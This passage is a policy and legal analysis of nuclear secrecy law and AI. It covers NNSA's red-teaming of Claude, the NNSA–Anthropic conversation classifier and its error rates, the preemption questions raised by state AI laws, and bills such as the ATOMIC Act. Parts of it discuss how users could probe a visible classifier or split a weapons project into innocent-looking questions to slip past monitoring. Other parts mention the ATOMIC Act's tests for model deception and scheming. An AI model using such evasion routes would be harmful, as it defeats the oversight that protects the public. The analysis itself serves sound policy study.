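DOE also had to report to the President every year and recommend any "corrective action", which could include steps to prevent the unauthorized disclosure of RD under the Atomic Energy Act. The White House evidently thought that a commercial model might disclose RD, but it treated this as a problem for officials to find by testing and then fix. The memorandum does not describe such a model as RD from the moment its developer trained it. This is only modest evidence against the born secret reading, because a presidential memorandum cannot change the Act and "corrective action" is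 vague enough to include moving a model onto approved computers.

All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office. NNSA's 120 days ran out on February 21, 2025, and the first annual report was due in July.

The instruction is no longer in force because in June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum is mostly about helping military and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster, and the testing it requires is mainly to check that the government's own systems are reliable and secure. Its public text does not direct NNSA to test commercial models for nuclear risk. The closest provision directs DOE and other agencies to partner with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming, but the purpose is to protect American AI technology from threats such as copying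 by competitors.

The nuclear task may survive in the classified annex that Trump promised in his memorandum within 90 days, which would have been early September. NNSA can also test a model without a presidential order if the developer agrees. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a separate June 2 executive order that lets developers submit advanced models for government review before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and Klare links the order mainly to hacking.

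### Red-teaming Claude

Anthropic's work with NNSA began before Biden's memorandum. Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with that model. According to Axios, the red-teaming started in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program scheduled to run until February 2025.

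NNSA tested the models in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Any Restricted Data a model produced would therefore stay on a system approved for it, and testers could use classified information in their questions.

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published the results of NNSA's tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Anthropic receives "only high-level metrics and guidance" from NNSA, according to the Claude Opus 4 system card, so it has to make release decisions without seeing the details of the tests.

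This silence is hard to interpret. Claude may have revealed nothing secret, or NNSA may have found a problem and preferred to help fix it quietly. Anthropic kept selling its models throughout, so any problem was apparently not serious enough for officials to stop the sales. If the government prosecuted Anthropic over a model that NNSA had tested, the company could argue that officials had known what the model could do and raised no objection. This would not make any secret public, but it would help show that the company had no reason to expect harm.

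### The 2025 classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started building their classifier, which labels conversations as harmless or concerning. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic staff then turned the list into software that can label conversations as they happen.

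Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on artificial conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate several hundred more, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the prompts' correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

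Anthropic published three results from its preliminary testing in August 2025:

- The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts.
- It did not flag any of the harmless ones.
- Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The widely reported 96% is the third of these figures, not the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier catches. The classifier missed 5.2% of dangerous conversations. Axios first reported that the 5.2% were harmless conversations wrongly marked as harmful, and later corrected the story.

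The three figures also give a rough share of harmful prompts in the test. Since the classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must all be harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so harmful prompts must have made up about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, that would be about 220 harmful and 80 harmless.

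A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but the true false alarm rate could still be well above zero. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80, and one that wrongly flagged 3.7% would have about a 5% chance.

### When harmful requests are rare

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but in ordinary use almost none are. If a developer checked a million conversations, 100 of them about developing a nuclear weapon, and the classifier still detected 94.8% of those, it would miss about five. The number of false alarms would depend on the false positive rate, which Anthropic's test was too small to measure precisely.

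| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real cases flagged | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. A program that labeled every conversation harmless would be right 99.99% of the time and catch nobody.

The actual false alarm rate across all conversations is probably well below 1%, because most have nothing to do with nuclear physics and are easy to label. The difficult ones come from students, historians and people following the news. Anthropic found that its classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East after crises there drew attention to nuclear weapons.

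The company dealt with these by adding a second step, in which another system summarizes several flagged conversations together and judges them with more context. If such a step removed 99% of the false alarms in the last row of the table, about 100 would remain alongside the 95 real cases, few enough for people to review them all. But it might also dismiss some of the real cases.

Conversations the classifier misses are harder to study than false alarms, because nobody reviews the ones it passes as harmless. Anthropic's best evidence from real use is that the classifier flagged test prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This shows that it works on openly alarming requests, but is weak evidence that it would catch a careful user who splits a project into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic has not published how many of the red-teamers' prompts the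 classifier missed.

The classifier also monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it. If that share had been 10%, the classifier would have caught about nine or ten of the 100 real cases in the example, however accurate it was.

### What can cross the secrecy barrier

NNSA could not give Anthropic the secrets it wanted the company to protect, so it wrote the list of indicators "at a classification level such that it could be shared" with Anthropic's team. The list may still not be open to everyone, since the government also limits access to some unclassified nuclear information.

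This approach fits DOE's "no comment" policy fairly well, because an official can describe the general signs of weapons work without pointing to a secret document or confirming that a particular design is correct. Checking labels is riskier because each label reveals a little official information. That information is very limited when the prompt is a broad question, but if the prompt proposed a specific design, the label might suggest that the design was worth worrying about.

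Anthropic, for its part, did not want to give its users' conversations to the government. The artificial prompts let each side check the other's work without seeing the other's confidential material. But neither side could compare real conversations with real secrets, which would have been the most informative test.

Users could also probe the finished classifier if a service visibly blocks flagged prompts. Silent monitoring reveals much less, though a user whose account is closed could infer that some prompts were flagged. If NNSA labeled prompts by subject and apparent purpose, repeated testing would mostly show what officials consider suspicious. But if the labels depended on whether a technical statement was correct, a foreign weapons designer could use the classifier to check technical statements, almost as well as by asking a cooperative official.

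A classifier based only on subject and purpose will miss a secret in an answer to an innocent question. It still seems clearly the better design for a tool that millions of people can test, because the classifier itself can't reveal secrets.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily adopt it. Sharing would protect more users, but each company that ran the same classifier would give outsiders another place to test it.

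AI also makes it harder for DOE to decide what to release. In NSM-25, the White House told DOE and other agencies to consider how AI affects declassification, because AI systems had extracted information from records that officials had redacted. That instruction lapsed with the rest of the memorandum.

### Objections to the classifier

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, made the most substantial public objection in an October 2025 Wired article. Khlaaf argued that if Claude had not learned from sensitive nuclear material, its failure to reveal secrets might show only that it had little to reveal, not that NNSA had asked the right questions. In Khlaaf's view, a classifier based on such an inconclusive test and common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate.

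This is a good objection to treating the red-teaming as proof that NNSA's questions were thorough. To test whether a set of questions can expose a secret, NNSA would need to try them on a model known to contain one. It could do this on classified computers like those that already run AI models at Los Alamos, and NSM-25's plan for tests with RD and fine-tuned models would have allowed it. It is not publicly known whether NNSA has done so.

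The objection is weaker against the classifier, which looks for people trying to develop weapons. The classifier can be useful even if the model knows no secrets, because public information can also help such people and a later model may know more. Anthropic gave Wired a similar reply, saying that much of its safety work is building protections before a risk arises. That is reasonable, but it does not address Khlaaf's doubt about whether the indicators cover the right things.

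Khlaaf also thought the classifier fell far short of nuclear safeguards in the established legal and technical sense. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes the objective of those safeguards as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons through "early detection of the misuse of nuclear material or technology". In practice, inspectors check that nobody has diverted plutonium or enriched uranium. Anthropic uses "safeguards" more loosely, for anything that prevents misuse of its models. A classifier for conversations cannot replace inspections, and Anthropic has not suggested that it could.

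Khlaaf also worried that a lightly regulated company might gain access to very sensitive national security information. The published arrangements are fairly reassuring on this point, because NNSA tested Claude on government-approved systems and gave Anthropic only general results.

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists was more sympathetic. He told Wired that current models did not worry him much in most cases, but he thought caution was sensible because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years.

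### What developers publish about nuclear testing

Developers publish far more about biological weapons than about nuclear ones. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reported a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The nuclear section of the same card is one paragraph long. In it, Anthropic says that it runs no nuclear tests of its own, relies on NNSA and does not publish the results.

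Secrecy law probably accounts for much of this difference. Grading a test requires the correct answers. A company can hire biologists to write them for a biology test, but the correct answers to the most important nuclear questions may be RD.

OpenAI acknowledged this limit in the system card for its o1 model. Its 2024 tests of the model used nuclear questions that involved no classified information or RD. OpenAI wrote that this restricted what it could assess, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with DOE. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework listed nuclear and radiological risk as a subject for further research, separate from the main risks the company tracks, such as biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used a single threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a reader who learns that a model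 has reached it cannot tell whether help with nuclear weapons was a reason.

Anthropic's reports have included less information about nuclear risk over time. The late 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 still grouped nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones. The 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 summarized only chemical and biological weapons risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, set two weapons thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons, and its table of contents listed no nuclear section.

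In 2025 a reader could learn that NNSA was testing Anthropic's models, but the September 2026 card has no section on the subject. The omission does not prove that NNSA stopped testing Claude. Anthropic may have reorganized its reports, or it may have nothing it is allowed to publish.

Other companies may now have access to similar testing through the Commerce Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). According to NIST (2026), the agreements support testing in classified environments, and developers often provide versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions gives a better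 idea of what someone could do after getting around a company's protections.

Experts from other agencies can join these tests through TRAINS, a group the Commerce Department set up in November 2024. The Department of Energy's announcement listed radiological and nuclear security among the group's subjects, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names DOE as a member. NNSA could therefore be testing models from several companies through TRAINS, but neither agency has published any nuclear results.

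### Open-weight and foreign models

NNSA can download and test a published open-weight model without asking anyone, and NSM-25 expressly included such models. But the agency would have trouble acting on what it found, because anyone can run published weights without a classifier like Anthropic's.

The best time to test an open-weight model is before release, when the developer can still retrain it or keep the weights private. This requires the developer's cooperation. American companies have commercial reasons to cooperate, including government contracts, but a Chinese company has little reason to give an unreleased model to an American nuclear weapons agency. NNSA would also probably not want to tell the company which of the model's answers concerned the agency.

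CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models after its release, using nine public benchmarks in subjects such as cybersecurity, mathematics and natural science. Tests like these can show a foreign model's general physics ability, but not whether it reveals RD.

Foreign and open-weight models also limit how much the classifier can help. If a downloadable model answers a question as well as Claude does, someone Claude refuses can use it instead. The classifier matters most when Claude is clearly better than the unguarded alternatives. It may also help when a would-be weapons developer carelessly uses a monitored service anyway, since the company can notice the attempt.

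### Political and financial limits on the work

Anthropic's partnership with NNSA became politically vulnerable in early 2026. In late February, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

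NNSA has not announced the outcome of that review. Klare wrote in September that many agencies were still using Claude and that the dispute was in court. Trump's June memorandum directed security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against White House AI policies, but it lets agencies make exceptions for up to a year at a time, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for it. NNSA could seek a similar waiver for its tests. The voluntary arrangement does not firmly protect those tests from a dispute about military contracts, though it would be odd for such a dispute to stop the government from checking whether a widely used model gives away nuclear secrets.

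Congress allows NNSA to use its money for AI research, AI programs and the related computers only "to support the nuclear security missions of the Administration", according to AGORA's annotated copy of the provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. The provision became law on December 18, 2025, and applies to "any subsequent fiscal year", according to the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (2025).

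This limit should not prevent NNSA from testing commercial models for nuclear risk. The agency's missions include stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and the NNSA official who spoke publicly about the Claude tests in 2024 was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. The money could probably also pay for more classifiers.

NNSA would find it harder to use its computers and experts to test models for other dangers. NSM-25 had asked DOE to set up a pilot project for classified tests of chemical and biological risks. Under the new law, NNSA's laboratories can support national security AI work for an agency outside DOE if that agency pays the full cost and the work does not interfere with the laboratories' nuclear duties. For example, the Commerce Department could pay a weapons laboratory to help test a model for biological risks. Other parts of DOE can run their own AI programs,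 but this exception does not let them pay NNSA's laboratories for such work.

The spending provision allows but does not require NNSA to test commercial models. Representative Celeste Maloy's ATOMIC Act, a bill on AI and nuclear risk, has not become law.

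## State AI laws, federal preemption and bills in Congress

No law requires a developer to let NNSA test a commercial model, but California and New York have passed laws regulating how developers deal with catastrophic risks, including nuclear ones. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already give the federal government sole authority over the risks of nuclear information. If so, some state rules on AI would have no legal effect.

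They made this argument about an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. As they describe it, a developer would have been liable if its model produced new or non-public information that led directly to mass casualties, for example from a nuclear weapon. The argument has some force against that provision, but it is much weaker against the laws that California and New York later passed, which mostly require developers to explain what they are doing.

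### Whether the Act protects state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Heflin (2023), in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes three kinds:

- Express preemption, where Congress writes into a statute that it displaces state law.
- Conflict preemption, where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.
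- Field preemption, where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, even for rules that agree with its own.

The Atomic Energy Act has no express preemption clause, as the lead opinion noted in the Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). Zhang and Henderson therefore rely on field preemption. They add that the Act "does not contain a savings clause", which would preserve state law.

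This is wrong as a general statement about the Act, which has at least two such provisions. Section 271 preserves state authority over the generation and sale of nuclear electricity. Section 274(k), in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, protects states' power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

But neither provision gives much help to a state that wants to regulate nuclear information. Section 271 is about electric power. Section 274 lets states take over the regulation of certain nuclear materials by agreement with the federal government. Section 274(k) begins "Nothing in this section", so it only stops section 274 itself from reducing state power. The rules on Restricted Data (RD) are elsewhere in the Act, and no savings clause covers them. Zhang and Henderson are therefore right about this part of the Act, but the lack of a savings clause does not prove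 that Congress meant to exclude the states.

They could have relied more on section 274(m), which Congress passed in 1959 with the rest of section 274. It provides that no agreement with a state affects the federal power to issue rules "to protect restricted data". Congress was evidently willing to share control over some nuclear materials but not over nuclear secrets. The subsection is only modest evidence, since it preserves federal power without forbidding the states to do anything.

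### The Supreme Court's nuclear cases

The Supreme Court let the state law stand in all four of its main cases on whether the Act displaces state law. Those cases concerned the nuclear industry, not information.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), two utilities challenged a California law that barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court wrote that the federal government "has occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from powers that Congress had expressly given to the states. It upheld the law anyway because it accepted California's explanation that the waste problem made the plants a bad investment.

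*Pacific Gas* is the best of the four cases for Zhang and Henderson. The Court explained that once Congress has occupied a field, a state may not act on a matter that is "in any way regulated by the Federal Act". The Act plainly regulates the communication of RD. A state law that made it a crime to pass on nuclear secrets would probably fail this test, even if it copied the federal offense word for word. The Court had reached a similar result in *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), holding that federal statutes left no room for a state to prosecute sedition against the United States.

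*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) is more useful to the states. Karen Silkwood, who worked at an Oklahoma plutonium plant, had been contaminated with plutonium, and a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages under state law. The Supreme Court held that the Act did not bar such an award, even though it was meant to punish a company for unsafe handling of nuclear material. By the same reasoning, a state can arguably make an AI developer pay for a disaster that its model helped cause, as SB 1047 would have done. But the Court relied on evidence that Congress had expected injured people to keep suing under state law after nuclear accidents. No comparable evidence exists for disasters that follow from the disclosure of a secret.

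In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Court allowed a worker at a nuclear fuel plant to sue under state law over how the company treated her after she reported safety violations. Her lawsuit might have had some effect on safety at the plant, but not enough to bring it within the federal field. According to Heflin, a state law falls within that field if its purpose is radiological safety or if its effect on the safety of building and running plants is "direct and substantial".

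The most recent case, *Virginia Uranium*, concerned a state ban on uranium mining. Six justices upheld the ban because the Act leaves mining on private land unregulated. Justice Gorsuch and two others wrote that field preemption generally depends on what a state did, not why. Justice Ginsburg and the other two thought this discussion of motive went well beyond the case.

State legislators have openly worried about nuclear weapons, so motive matters in deciding whether the Act preempts their AI laws. After *Virginia Uranium*, that worry alone should not be enough to preempt a state law on AI development, which the Act does not regulate. But the decision would not protect a state law on communicating RD, because the Act already regulates that.

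### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks too and to report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

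A safety framework describes how a company tests its models, which results would worry it, and who decides whether to release a model. A company can write one without knowing any nuclear secrets. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating a nuclear weapon, so the framework has to address the subject. The company could explain that it blocks certain kinds of questions and that government experts test the model, without revealing anything about weapon design.

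The duty to publish a framework therefore does not regulate secret information, and the Act probably does not preempt it. Two other parts of SB 53 support this view. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, whereas a leaked secret remains RD even if many websites have copied it. California seems to have been concerned with the danger that models add rather than with secrecy. SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security or comply with federal law, which makes a direct conflict with the Act unlikely.

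Incident reports are more difficult. An alarming answer alone would seldom require a report, since most incidents SB 53 covers involve actual harm. But if someone used a model's answer in an attack and the answer contained RD, a report that quoted it would give RD to state officials without clearances. If the state insisted on seeing the answer, the company could not obey both laws, and federal law would prevail.

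The company could report the event and leave out the technical content. It would probably have to do this for every incident involving weapon design, because it could not learn before New York's 72-hour reporting deadline whether a particular answer was RD.

The whistleblower rules resemble the kind of lawsuit that the Court allowed in *English*, so federal law probably does not preempt them either. Even with these rules, an employee who sent a reporter the model's answer to prove a point could face federal prosecution if that answer contained RD.

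A state would have a much weaker legal case if it ordered developers to block every answer containing RD. State officials don't have DOE's classification guides, so a state court would have to decide what was secret without seeing the evidence. SB 1047 came closer to this problem than SB 53 does because its liability rule depended partly on whether information was already public. But a judge could have refused to apply that rule to nuclear weapons and left it in place for chemical and biological weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act does not cover.

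Congress could settle the matter by expressly preempting state AI laws. Zhang and Henderson note that the 2025 budget bill originally included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which was later removed. In spring 2026, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that Representative Sam Liccardo had withdrawn his support for another AI bill and suggested that its federal safety standards were too weak to justify overriding state laws.

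### The ATOMIC Act

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), known as the ATOMIC Act, covers only nuclear risk. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9965 on July 27, 2026. It would direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program.

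According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office, the national laboratories would test whether a model generates sensitive nuclear information, gets around its safety limits, deceives people or behaves unpredictably when the stakes are high. Developers would have to give testers secure access and technical information, and the government would have to protect the developers' trade secrets. DOE would send Congress a first report within a year and annual updates after that, until the program ended after seven years.

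This would make it harder for a change of president or a dispute over a military contract to end the existing voluntary testing. It is less clear what would happen to a model that did badly, and the sponsors' summary mentions no power to block a release. Maloy told the Deseret News that the aim was to learn "what capabilities AI has". Her aide Andrew Caprio said that testing was "not putting guardrails on it" and that any guardrails were a discussion for later. Jacobs, however, called the bill's measures "common-sense guardrails".

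#### What counts as an "AI nuclear incident"

The Deseret News lists five kinds of event that the bill would define as an AI nuclear incident:

- A model generates information or assistance that is likely to help someone unlawfully develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material.
- A model generates Restricted Data.
- Someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
- A foreign terrorist organization or foreign adversary gains unauthorized access to such a system, or manipulates or interferes with it.
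- A model engages in "scheming behavior" relating to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The item on Restricted Data (RD) assumes that a commercial model can generate RD, and does so when it answers. That fits the born secret reading better than it fits DOE's regulations. Under those regulations, a new answer could become an incident only once the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signed a determination. An answer that matched a secret already in DOE's guides might count as an incident immediately, if a rediscovered secret needs no signature.

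The bill also lists RD separately from dangerous assistance. This is consistent with existing law, under which an answer can be RD without helping anyone build a weapon.

Read literally, the definition would also cover a classified model at a weapons laboratory, which may routinely generate RD as part of its intended use, though the sponsors presumably had commercial models in mind.

None of this is good evidence of what the Atomic Energy Act already means. Two representatives writing in 2026 cannot show what Congress intended in 1954, and a bill that has not passed does not change the law. In *Pacific Gas*, the Supreme Court said it was "correctly reluctant" to draw conclusions from Congress's failure to act. The bill does show that its sponsors think the government should look for and count cases in which a model produces RD, but they have not proposed treating the model itself as RD.

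The bill could still affect a developer's position under existing law. If the laboratories told a developer that its model had generated RD on a certain subject, the developer would find it hard to claim later that it had no reason to expect harm.

#### Who would have to take part

The sponsors' summary limits the bill to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. The Deseret News also reports a computing threshold, saying an AI system is "advanced" if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The newspaper gives this figure as a rate per second, which is probably a mistake, since no computer comes near that speed. It treats the two thresholds as alternatives, but the bill may use the first to define which developers it covers and the second to define which models.

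The difference matters because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the laboratories could test only models above the computing threshold, a developer could build a very capable model that stayed below it and was never tested. If spending $2 billion were enough, the laboratories could test that model no matter how efficiently the developer had trained it.

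For the same reason, a fixed number of operations will correspond to a more capable model each year. California's SB 53 also has this problem because it uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Computing power also isn't a very good measure of nuclear risk. A small model fine-tuned on specialized weapons literature could deserve more attention than a large one trained on little of it.

Caprio defended leaving out smaller companies by arguing that many of them train their models on answers from larger companies' models, so testing the large models would in effect test the small ones too. This is partly right, since a model trained that way may learn the same facts. But it may not learn to refuse the same questions, and its developer may add training data that the larger company never used.

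#### Where the bill stands

ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the bill was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. The American Institute of Physics' legislation tracker entry, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), lists introduction as the only action so far. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

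The same committee has moved faster on a voluntary approach. In June 2026 it passed the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, as part of a package described in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The version that the House Science Committee (2026) prepared for the committee meeting would let companies outside foreign adversary countries agree to classified or unclassified evaluations of several risks, including nuclear threats. This would write into law something close to the Commerce Department's existing agreements with developers.

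### The Senate's broader bill

The ATOMIC Act closely resembles an earlier, tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. That bill would also create a seven-year testing program at DOE, but it covers far more than nuclear risk and carries heavy fines.

| | ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) | S. 2938 |
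| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | Nuclear only | Loss of control, weaponization, critical infrastructure, civil liberties, jobs and others |
| Who runs the tests | NNSA and the national laboratories | DOE |
| What developers hand over | Secure access and technical information | On request, code, training data, weights and other details |
| Penalty | None in the sponsors' summary | At least $1 million for each day of violation |
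| Effect on release | No ban in the sponsors' summary | No release unless the developer is taking part |

Under S. 2938, "deploy" includes publishing an open-weight model, so a developer would have to join the program before releasing the weights, which cannot be recalled once published. DOE could also ask for the weights and examine them on classified computers.

FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that systems "would be sidelined" under S. 2938's ban on release until the developer shows that it complies. To comply, the developer must take part in the program and hand over what DOE requests, but the bill does not require the model to pass. If testers found that a model reliably stated a nuclear secret, S. 2938 alone would not stop the developer from releasing it, and the government would have to rely on the Atomic Energy Act or some other law.

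S. 2938 also requires DOE to give each participant a formal report that "clearly identifies" the risks it found. That is reasonable for hacking or deception. But in nuclear weapons testing, DOE could not tell a company whose staff have no clearances exactly which answers contained RD, so it would probably have to send something as general as the guidance Anthropic gets from NNSA.

The bill's breadth also creates a funding problem. According to AGORA's summary, a 2025 law limits NNSA's own AI spending to nuclear security, so the agency could not easily pay for tests on jobs or civil liberties unless Congress changed the limit. The ATOMIC Act would avoid this problem by staying within NNSA's usual work.

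PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed S. 2938 as before the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026. The bill will also lapse in January. It has no clause displacing state law.

### What officials can do without a new law

While these bills were pending, the government used other means to restrict AI models. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, a request that Transformer described as having no specific legal authority behind it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". When the government formally restricted two Anthropic models that June, it reportedly relied on export controls, not the Atomic Energy Act. Concerns about hacking reportedly prompted both actions, so they do not show how officials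 would treat a model that revealed nuclear secrets.

Zhang and Henderson want a more predictable approach, with published thresholds and guidance on how developers should assess the risk that a model is "born secret". The ATOMIC Act's thresholds would not provide this, because they determine which companies and models the laboratories test. A developer can't tell from its budget or computing costs whether its model's answers are RD.

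DOE could publish much of this guidance now without revealing anything about weapons. It could tell developers whom to contact about an alarming answer, how to store and send it safely, and whether to stop testing once they have one. It could also state whether a model's rediscovery of an existing secret needs a signed determination, which would remove one of the largest uncertainties in its regulations.

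The thresholds would have to be fairly crude, because a more exact one, such as the ability to explain a particular idea correctly, would reveal which idea mattered. DOE could base them on public tests of physics and engineering, on whether a system can run its own simulations, or on whether its developer had trained it on a large collection of weapons literature.

DOE also can't promise that a developer who follows its guidance will be safe from prosecution, because the Attorney General decides whether to prosecute. A joint statement with the Justice Department would be more useful, especially if it protected developers who accidentally generate RD during testing and promptly report it. Smaller companies would probably benefit most. The ATOMIC Act's sponsors say it would not cover companies that have spent less than $2 billion, and Zhang and Henderson thought these companies were the least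 likely to settle these questions in private conversations with officials.

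## Whether secrecy about weapon design still slows proliferation

Secrecy about weapon design is justified only if it slows governments or groups that want a nuclear weapon. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory tested how far outsiders could get in designing one without classified information.

### The Nth Country Experiment

When the experiment began in spring 1964, four countries had tested nuclear weapons. American officials worried that an unknown number of others would follow, which they called the Nth country problem. The Livermore laboratory asked two new physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that could change a small country's standing abroad. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

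The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records that the government has released so far. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but they had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took about three years and a total of three person-years of effort.

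A State Department notice reported that the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the summary report, told people at briefings that the only unclassified facts were that the physicists had used public sources and that they had succeeded. The rest was Restricted Data. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of public books and articles they read, presumably for the same reason that it won't tell AI developers which web pages to leave out of their training data.

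Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, were less impressed. The laboratory's calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers, and Eby and Germain thought confidence in the expected size of the explosion was "unwarranted". Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling him that the bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein considers that phrase too vague to establish the bomb's yield and suspects an explosion of a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) treats the outcome as undetermined because so much of the record is still secret.

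These accounts may not conflict. A State Department official might call a design workable even if the bomb would explode with much less force than its designers predicted.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that a few able physicists could get a long way toward designing a bomb from public sources, even in the 1960s, but weaker evidence that any small group could. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But the three chose a harder type of bomb than necessary, partly because it was a more interesting problem. A government in a hurry might have chosen an easier one.

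### Material as the main barrier

The physicists only had to produce a design on paper, which took three person-years altogether. They did not have to obtain nuclear material, make the parts, assemble them or test the result. According to an estimate in an appendix to the summary report, a country would need about $60 million for plants to produce the plutonium and about $10 million a year to run them, including the salaries of several hundred people.

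This difference in scale is the main reason to think controls on material matter more than controls on information. Producing material is also easier to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enriching uranium or extracting plutonium produces detectable emissions or requires large, visible plants, whereas the final work on a weapon can happen in a small laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, therefore concentrates on material. This approach has failed before, when inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret program, which came to light in 1991.

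The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Anthropic planned to share its classifier with, has reached a similar view. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that physical barriers and mature security rules reduce the risk from AI much more in the nuclear field than in biology or hacking. The paper identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge", as the main bottleneck.

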